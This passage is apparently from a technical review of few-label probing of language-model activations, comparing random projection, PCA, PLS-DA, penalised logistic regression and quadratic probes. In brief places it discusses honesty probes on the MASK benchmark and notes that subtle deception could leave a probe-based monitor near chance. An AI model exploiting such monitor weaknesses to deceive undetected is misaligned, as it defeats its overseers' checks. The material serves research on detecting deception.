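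These networks are an unusually favourable case. Fine-tuning trained the final layer to separate the classes, so differences between classes make up much of its variation. BERT's task has three classes, whose averages span only two directions, and 64 random dimensions can easily preserve those if the remaining noise is small. A probe usually looks for a feature that the layer was not trained to separate, and that feature may account for very little of the variance, as in the activations that Lee and colleagues studied.

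The training sets were also large. The standard ones contain 50,000 images for the ResNet task and about 393,000 sentence pairs for BERT's. With so many labels, a linear classifier's weights can be estimated well in the full space, so random projection isn't needed to make estimation easier. The experiment shows that a single projection can keep most of the useful information in trained features. It doesn't test whether projection helps when labels are few, and it doesn't combine several projections.

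An ensemble on activations also needs a base classifier. In their reply to comments, Cannings and Samworth suggest either picking LDA, QDA or nearest neighbours at random for each projection, or trying all three on every projection and keeping the combination of projection and classifier with the lowest leave-one-out error. In simulations, both versions did about as well as the best single classifier in three of four models and slightly worse in the other. Trying all three seems risky for a small probe dataset, since it triples the number of candidates to rank using the same few labels.

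### Keeping the directions of largest variance

PCA needs no labels, and unlabelled activations are easy to collect, so it is an obvious alternative to random projection. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used PCA in probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. The training data were 3,200 examples from Twitter and 384 from Reddit. For the mean-difference probe, keeping only the top 64 components changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 at every layer tested.

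A mean-difference probe should behave roughly this way, because it weights each direction by the gap between the class averages, and a direction with little total variance can't have a large gap. The discarded directions therefore contribute little to the score unless many small gaps add up. Logistic regression and LDA, however, can give a large weight to a low-variance direction with a small gap.

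Based on this result, Yao and colleagues nevertheless use 64 components for logistic regression and a support vector machine too, without testing those two in the full space. They add that the 64th component explains less than 1% of the variance, but thousands of further components could together still explain much of it. On the Twitter data, the trained probes were clearly better than the mean difference, with an AUROC at the last token of 0.85 to 0.9 compared with about 0.8. With the 384 Reddit examples, the advantage was small. The larger number of Twitter labels probably explains part of this gap, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

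Discarding low-variance directions can do damage that a test on the original dataset won't reveal. Bhandari and colleagues projected Gemma's activations onto the directions of largest variance in the TriviaQA training data and retrained the neural network on 643,000 examples. They then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on two datasets not used in training, including PopQA, which contains questions about obscure people, places and works.

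| Directions kept (d) | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | not above chance |

With 64 directions, the probe keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it keeps 72% on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on PopQA is near or below 0.5 at most layers. Testing only on TriviaQA would therefore suggest that a few dozen directions are nearly enough.

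The evidence comes from one model and one kind of probe. The PopQA labels are also less reliable than the TriviaQA labels, because the automatic marking counts requests for clarification as wrong answers. About 4% of Gemma's responses on PopQA are requests to clarify which person or thing the question refers to, compared with 0.3% on the TriviaQA test questions.

Averaged LDA doesn't have this weakness, because a large ensemble gives some weight to every direction. It might therefore transfer to new data better than a probe that uses 64 principal components. Ridge LDA and penalised logistic regression also give some weight to every direction, so averaged LDA would have no advantage over them in this respect.

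### Directions chosen with labels

The label-guided combinations in Lee and colleagues' experiments come from partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). Its first direction is the mean difference. The method then removes from the activations whatever the resulting score explains, looks for the direction that best tracks the label in what remains, and repeats. After three steps, the directions span the same space as

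ĝ, Σ̂ĝ and Σ̂²ĝ,

where ĝ is the estimated mean difference. A classifier that combines these three vectors can correct for part of the covariance without inverting a matrix. PLS-DA is therefore a form of regularisation, with the number of directions playing the role that λ plays in ridge LDA.

PLS-DA was the only reduction in these experiments that beat a full-dimensional probe when labels were scarce. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, PLS-DA with three directions had a higher AUROC than full-dimensional logistic regression at n = 200 and below, but a lower one at n = 500 and above. The paper plots these results without listing the AUROC at each sample size, so it is clearer which method did better than by how much.

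The crossover supports using very few dimensions when n is around 200 or less, but not choosing them by random projection. PLS-DA starts from the labelled class averages, whereas a random projection to three dimensions would almost certainly miss most of the signal.

It is also uncertain whether PLS-DA would beat a well-tuned penalty. Lee and colleagues generally used C = 0.001, the best value in a sweep over full datasets. If they kept it for the smaller samples, the equivalent ridge constant of 4/(nC) would have risen from about 1 with the full TruthfulQA training set to 8 at n = 500, 20 at n = 200 and 80 at n = 50. That would have pushed the full-dimensional probe towards the mean difference, which is weak on these data. Some extra penalty is reasonable when labels are few, but this may not be the right amount. A fair comparison would choose both λ and the number of PLS-DA directions separately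 at each sample size, using only the labels available.

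## Experiments on activations: few labels and quadratic probes

Ordinary probes, trained with a penalty and no projection, have worked with ten or fewer positive examples, at least on tasks that are easy for the model. Quadratic probes could in principle use differences in covariance between the classes, but so far they have classified only about as well as linear ones, even with roughly 69,000 labelled prompts.

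### One to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 kinds of probe on spam and honesty. The spam probes used activations from Gemma-2-9b. The honesty probes used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to the MASK benchmark, in which the model is first asked a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressured to answer differently.

Several of the probes were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. They gave the two classes equal total weight, so a single positive example counted as much as all 1,750 negatives. Others scored an activation by how much closer its direction was to the positive average than to the negative average, which is nearly a mean-difference probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test LDA or the mean difference, and list both as future work.

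They mainly compared training on every available negative with training on only as many negatives as positives. The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five best probes. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches when its threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
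| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages, probes trained on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages, probes trained on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives take almost no effort to collect, but the improvement from them did not carry over reliably from emails to text messages. These gains are the most precise part of the result because absolute AUROCs appear only in plots.

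The spam test was also easier than it sounds. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to detect information the model has, so they kept only test emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly. Asking the model would therefore score 100% on that test set. A monitor for deception could not rely on asking the model, and might have to detect something the model represents less clearly.

Doubling the number of positive examples with synthetic spam from GPT-4o-mini raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes. Larger amounts of synthetic spam hurt the probes based on class averages most, probably because some of the generated emails were very similar and pulled the average towards them. The improvement has to come from information about spam that GPT-4o-mini already had, since the real examples stayed the same. Synthetic examples might help much less with an unfamiliar kind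 of misbehaviour.

Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples. In the Qwen3 family, this trend held unevenly from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, although the activations grow from 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions over that range. If the dimension p alone determined how many labels a probe needs, probes on the larger models should have needed more.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary baselines

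Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested few-label probes much more widely, on 113 two-class datasets. They used 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples and test sets averaging 1,945 examples. Most results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help when labels are scarce. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here with between 16,000 and a million entries. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "mentions of living rooms." Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a logistic probe on those. This method uses labels to reduce dimension, but it starts from directions that already tend to be meaningful. If reducing dimension were the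 best way to cope with few labels, this method should have had a good chance of helping.

The competing methods were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, principal component analysis followed by unpenalized logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without them.

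Adding the autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training size, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. An autoencoder probe still had the best validation score on up to 40 of the 113 datasets in some settings. Comparing more candidates on the same few labels makes it more likely that one scores best by luck, and the voting ensemble has the same weakness.

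These results are indirect evidence against using random projection when labels are few. A random projection starts with less information than a trained dictionary, but an ensemble that averages over projections keeps every direction, unlike a selection of 128 features. The main results also combine the ordinary methods, so they don't show whether principal components or the L2 penalty did better with the fewest labels.

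The strength of the baseline mattered a lot. Autoencoder probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use all tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. If a projection ensemble beats an untuned probe, a similarly unequal comparison could explain the difference.

### Tuning the penalty

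Gao and colleagues measured how much a well-chosen penalty helps. They trained probes at every layer of six models on six datasets and picked the best layer by validation accuracy. The table compares four alternatives with RAPTOR, their logistic probe with a tuned L2 penalty. The last column shows how similar a probe's direction stayed when they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the data (1 means identical).

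| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| xRFM, a nonlinear method | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning added 3.1 percentage points over the fixed penalty. On the CommonClaim dataset, even the mean difference beat the fixed penalty in all six models, so a badly chosen penalty can be worse than ignoring the covariance.

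The fixed penalty was a weak baseline, though. It corresponds to C = 1 on rescaled activations, which is roughly a ridge constant of 4/n times the average variance. With 4,000 examples, that is a thousandth of the average variance, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's best probes used between one and three times the average variance. Much of the gain may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a rule could set without validation labels. The problem is smaller with fewer labels, since C = 1 gives a fifth of the average variance at n = 20.

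Gaussian Concept Subspace is the method in this comparison most similar to an ensemble. It represents a concept as a distribution over probe directions and averages over them. This made its directions more stable than RAPTOR's, but it was less accurate in 33 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. Making a probe less random does not help much if every member of the ensemble has the same bias.

None of this directly tests very small samples, because the probes trained on 64% of each dataset. Gao and colleagues varied n in 12 settings, and accuracy rose roughly as their theory predicted, with a median correlation of 0.90. They report the correlation at whichever penalty made it highest. They conclude that accuracy depends on the ratio n/p rather than on n itself. But p stayed fixed while they varied n, and it was similar in the two models they used, so their results are consistent with either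 explanation.

### Why these probes stay above chance

A penalty stops a badly estimated covariance from ruining the probe, but the class averages are still noisy. This noise does less harm when the effective dimension p_eff is far below p.

The gains from extra negatives help show whether this was true in Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests. For a mean-difference probe, the noise is proportional to p_eff(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), so adding unlimited negatives to balanced classes can at most halve it. The next table applies the AUROC formula to a separation of 3, with 1,750 negatives in the unbalanced case.

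| Positives | p_eff = 100, balanced | p_eff = 100, all negatives | p_eff = 3,584, balanced | p_eff = 3,584, all negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

With an effective dimension (p_eff) of 100, extra negatives add about 0.05 to 0.06 when there are 1 to 10 positives and almost nothing when there are 100. This is close to what Tyagi and Heimersheim observed. If the noise were equal in all 3,584 directions, the gain would instead grow with the number of positives, reaching 0.06 at 100 positives. The observed results therefore suggest that the probing problem was much easier than the one the equal-noise theory describes. The values 100 and 3 are only illustrative, and a larger separation could produce a similar pattern with a larger p_eff.

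A strong signal has the same effect as a low effective dimension. With ten positives and equal noise, an AUROC of 0.95 would need a separation of nearly 7, but this falls to 3.25 if p_eff is 100. Spam, sentiment and simple factual statements may well have separations this large in a large model. A subtle or rare form of deception may not, and then the same ten examples could leave the probe close to chance.

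### A quadratic probe from Gaussian discriminant analysis

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, built a quadratic probe for activations directly from the QDA formula. Multiplying out its brackets gives

f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b,

A = −½(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹),  w = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀.

The matrix A vanishes when the covariances are equal, and the probe becomes LDA.

The full matrix A is too large to estimate from few examples, so Zhu and Khalili offer two ways to simplify it. One is a low-rank probe trained with the logistic loss, in which A = ½(UVᵀ + VUᵀ) and U and V are p × R matrices. When R = 1, the quadratic part is the product of two weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. With p = 4,096, the whole probe then has 12,289 parameters, about three times as many as a linear probe.

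The other keeps the Gaussian formula but replaces each class's covariance with

(1 − λ)(Σ̂ₖ + Σ̂) + λ · (tr Σ̂ₖ / p) · I,

where Σ̂ is the pooled covariance and λ runs from 0 to 1. This lets a small class borrow most of its covariance from the larger one. Zhu and Khalili describe λ = 1 as the mean-difference probe, which is exact only if the two classes have the same total variance. Otherwise a term in the squared length of x remains.

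They tested the low-rank version as a classifier of harmful and harmless prompts:

| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.9% | 0.997 |
| Quadratic, rank 1 | 88.9% | 0.992 |
| Quadratic, rank 2 | 91.7% | 0.980 |
| Quadratic, rank 4 | 94.7% | 0.996 |

The rank-4 probe had the highest accuracy, but the linear probe had the highest AUROC. That AUROC left almost no room for improvement, so this test could hardly have shown a benefit from curvature. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so a probe might partly separate them by style.

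Zhu and Khalili wanted the quadratic probe mainly for steering, where it did help. Its gradient changes with the activation, so it can push each activation in a different direction. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, steering with the quadratic probe scored 20.4% for answers being both true and informative, compared with 13.3% for steering along a linear probe's direction. When they replaced the varying direction with its average, the score fell to 13.5%. A quadratic term can therefore help change a model's behaviour even when it adds nothing to detection.

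### Polynomial probes with 69,000 prompts

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026) trained curved probes on a harder task with far more data. They used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones. They set aside a fifth of its 86,800 training prompts for validation, which left about 69,000 for training.

Their probe is a polynomial of degree five:

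s(x) = b + wᵀx + Σₖ Σᵣ cₖᵣ (uₖᵣᵀx)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each added term projects the activation onto 64 learned directions, raises the results to a power and takes a weighted sum. Without this low-rank constraint, the number of weights would grow as pᵏ. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add one degree at a time. A monitor can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear, and compute the higher terms only for doubtful prompts.

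The table gives test scores as F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear | Low-rank quadratic | Degree-five polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 83.8 |

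The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,725 test prompts, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing the probes on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty, but the smaller differences could still be due to chance. In some models, the gain reached 10% for particular categories of harm, so an average can hide cases where curvature matters.

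The gain also shrank on new data. For Qwen3, the polynomial was 1.85 points better on validation prompts drawn from the training collection, but only 0.04 better on the separate test set. Oldfield and colleagues say they haven't explored small training sets and expect both polynomials and neural networks to need stronger regularisation when data is limited.

### How much a difference in variance is worth

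If the classes have the same mean but different variances along one direction, the best score is the squared distance from the mean. Its AUROC is (2/π) · arctan(√r), where r is the ratio of the variances. A ratio of 1.3 gives an AUROC of 0.54. Reaching 0.75 takes a ratio of 5.8, whereas means that differ by only 0.95 standard deviations are enough to reach it. Many small differences in variance can add up to a strong signal, but the probe has to learn which directions they are in.

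Ten positives are far too few to estimate the variances a quadratic probe needs. A variance estimated from ten examples has a standard error of 47%. Even if all 4,096 coordinates were uncorrelated and had the same variance in both classes, the estimates from the ten positives would range from a tenth of the true variance to 3.5 times it. An unregularised quadratic probe would treat these errors as differences between the classes. Averaging over projections, as Deb and colleagues' quadratic ensemble does, can't supply the missing information.

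It is also unclear whether curved boundaries help much on real activations. Lee and colleagues found nearly identical eigenvalues in the two classes, though this doesn't rule out differences in direction. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the nonlinear method and penalised logistic regression scored within 0.3 points of each other at the best layer. Averaged over all layers, the nonlinear method did better on statements about cities, by 1.3 points when all statements about a city were on the same side of the split. Curved boundaries may be more useful at layers where the model has not yet formed a clear linear direction, but there is little reason to probe those layers if a better one is available.

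### Shuffled labels and random directions

The random-label control needs some care when labels are few. If one shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it against the true labels, an average AUROC other than 0.5 suggests that information has leaked from the test set.

The spread of scores under shuffled labels matters as much as their average. With 100 equally noisy directions and a class separation of 3, a mean-difference probe trained on ten correctly labelled examples per class has an AUROC of about 0.88. With shuffled labels, one probe in twenty would still score above 0.73, because two random groups of ten often differ along the direction that separates the classes. An AUROC of 0.7 from a single few-label probe is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the labels, and should be compared with the whole distribution of scores from many shuffles.

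The control also has to repeat, with the shuffled labels, every choice that uses labels, such as the layer, the penalty or the projections to keep. Otherwise it omits the step most likely to produce a good result by chance.

A random-direction control is more informative if one projects the activations into d random dimensions and trains a classifier there on the same few labels. This baseline is also necessary for a projection ensemble, because it measures how well a single member of the ensemble performs.

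Neither control detects a flaw in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They also found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. With only a handful of examples, a researcher can read them all and look for such shortcuts.

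Wrong labels also do more damage in a small sample. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. If one of ten examples labelled positive is actually negative, the expected average of the positive class moves a tenth of the way towards that of the negative class.

### Repeated draws of the training set

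Two sets of five positives can give quite different probes. In the example with an effective dimension of 100 and a separation of 3, the AUROC would have a standard deviation across draws of about 0.03 with 1,750 negatives and 0.04 with five. Real examples are less uniform than Gaussian ones, so the variation is probably larger. An AUROC difference of a few hundredths between two methods means little after one draw. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ten draws for their main results. Giving every method the same draws makes comparisons more precise.

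Extra draws cannot make up for a small test set. If the true AUROC is 0.9 and there are only ten positive test examples, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, however many negatives there are. It therefore makes sense to develop few-label methods on a behaviour with plentiful labels, but train on only a few of them. Any labels used for tuning should count towards the number the method is said to use. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's additional results with a tuned penalty, the stated number of positives excludes those used for cross-validation.

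Repeated draws can also show whether the probe's direction is right. The cosine between two mean-difference probes trained on separate examples is roughly the squared cosine between either probe and the true direction. With 100 labels each, equal noise in all p = 4,096 dimensions and a separation of 3, two such probes would have a cosine of only 0.05.

This works only if the examples don't overlap. Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the data in each run, so any two runs shared most of their examples. A mean-difference probe would have an average similarity of 0.8 between runs even if the classes were identical. Its measured value of 0.99 is still impressive against that baseline. The logistic probes' values of 0.81 and 0.90 are harder to interpret because their baseline could differ.

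Splitting related examples between training and test sets can also distort comparisons between probes. Gao and colleagues found that RAPTOR was 1.94 points more accurate than the nonlinear method on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements. When they kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split, the advantage fell to 0.01 points.

### A network with random weights

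Even a probe that passes these controls may not show that the model learned anything about the label. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can also read many quantities accurately from a large enough network with random weights. In their simulation, where the inputs depend on two hidden numbers, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide, matching its accuracy on a trained one.

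They propose three further tests. The first predicts the activations from the probed quantities, rather than the reverse, and measures how much of the variation those quantities can explain. In a network 1,024 units wide, they explained 99% after training with a strong penalty on the weights, 78% after training without it, and about 20% with random weights. The second test checks whether the directions of largest variance are linear functions of the probed quantities. The third checks whether a probe trained in one setting works in another.

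For a language model, the natural counterpart is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe detects spam equally well there, it is probably picking up individual words that can still be detected after random processing. Kutluozen and colleagues studied only simulations and vision models, so how often this happens with text is untested.

The reverse test is unreliable with few labels. With 20 labelled examples, a random split into two groups explains about 5% of the variance on average. That is more than the mean-difference direction explained in Lee and colleagues' activations, even though the classes there did differ. Unlabelled activations can't fix this, because the test depends on the class averages.

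But it is harder for a probe to succeed with few labels than with many. Kutluozen and colleagues show that a good linear readout exists in a random network, but they do not bound the number of labels a probe needs to find it. If the relevant direction has little variance compared with the rest, the effective dimension is large, and ten positives will usually not be enough for a mean-difference probe. When such a probe works on new examples, the feature it detects is probably prominent in the activations, although it may still be a superficial one, such as punctuation.
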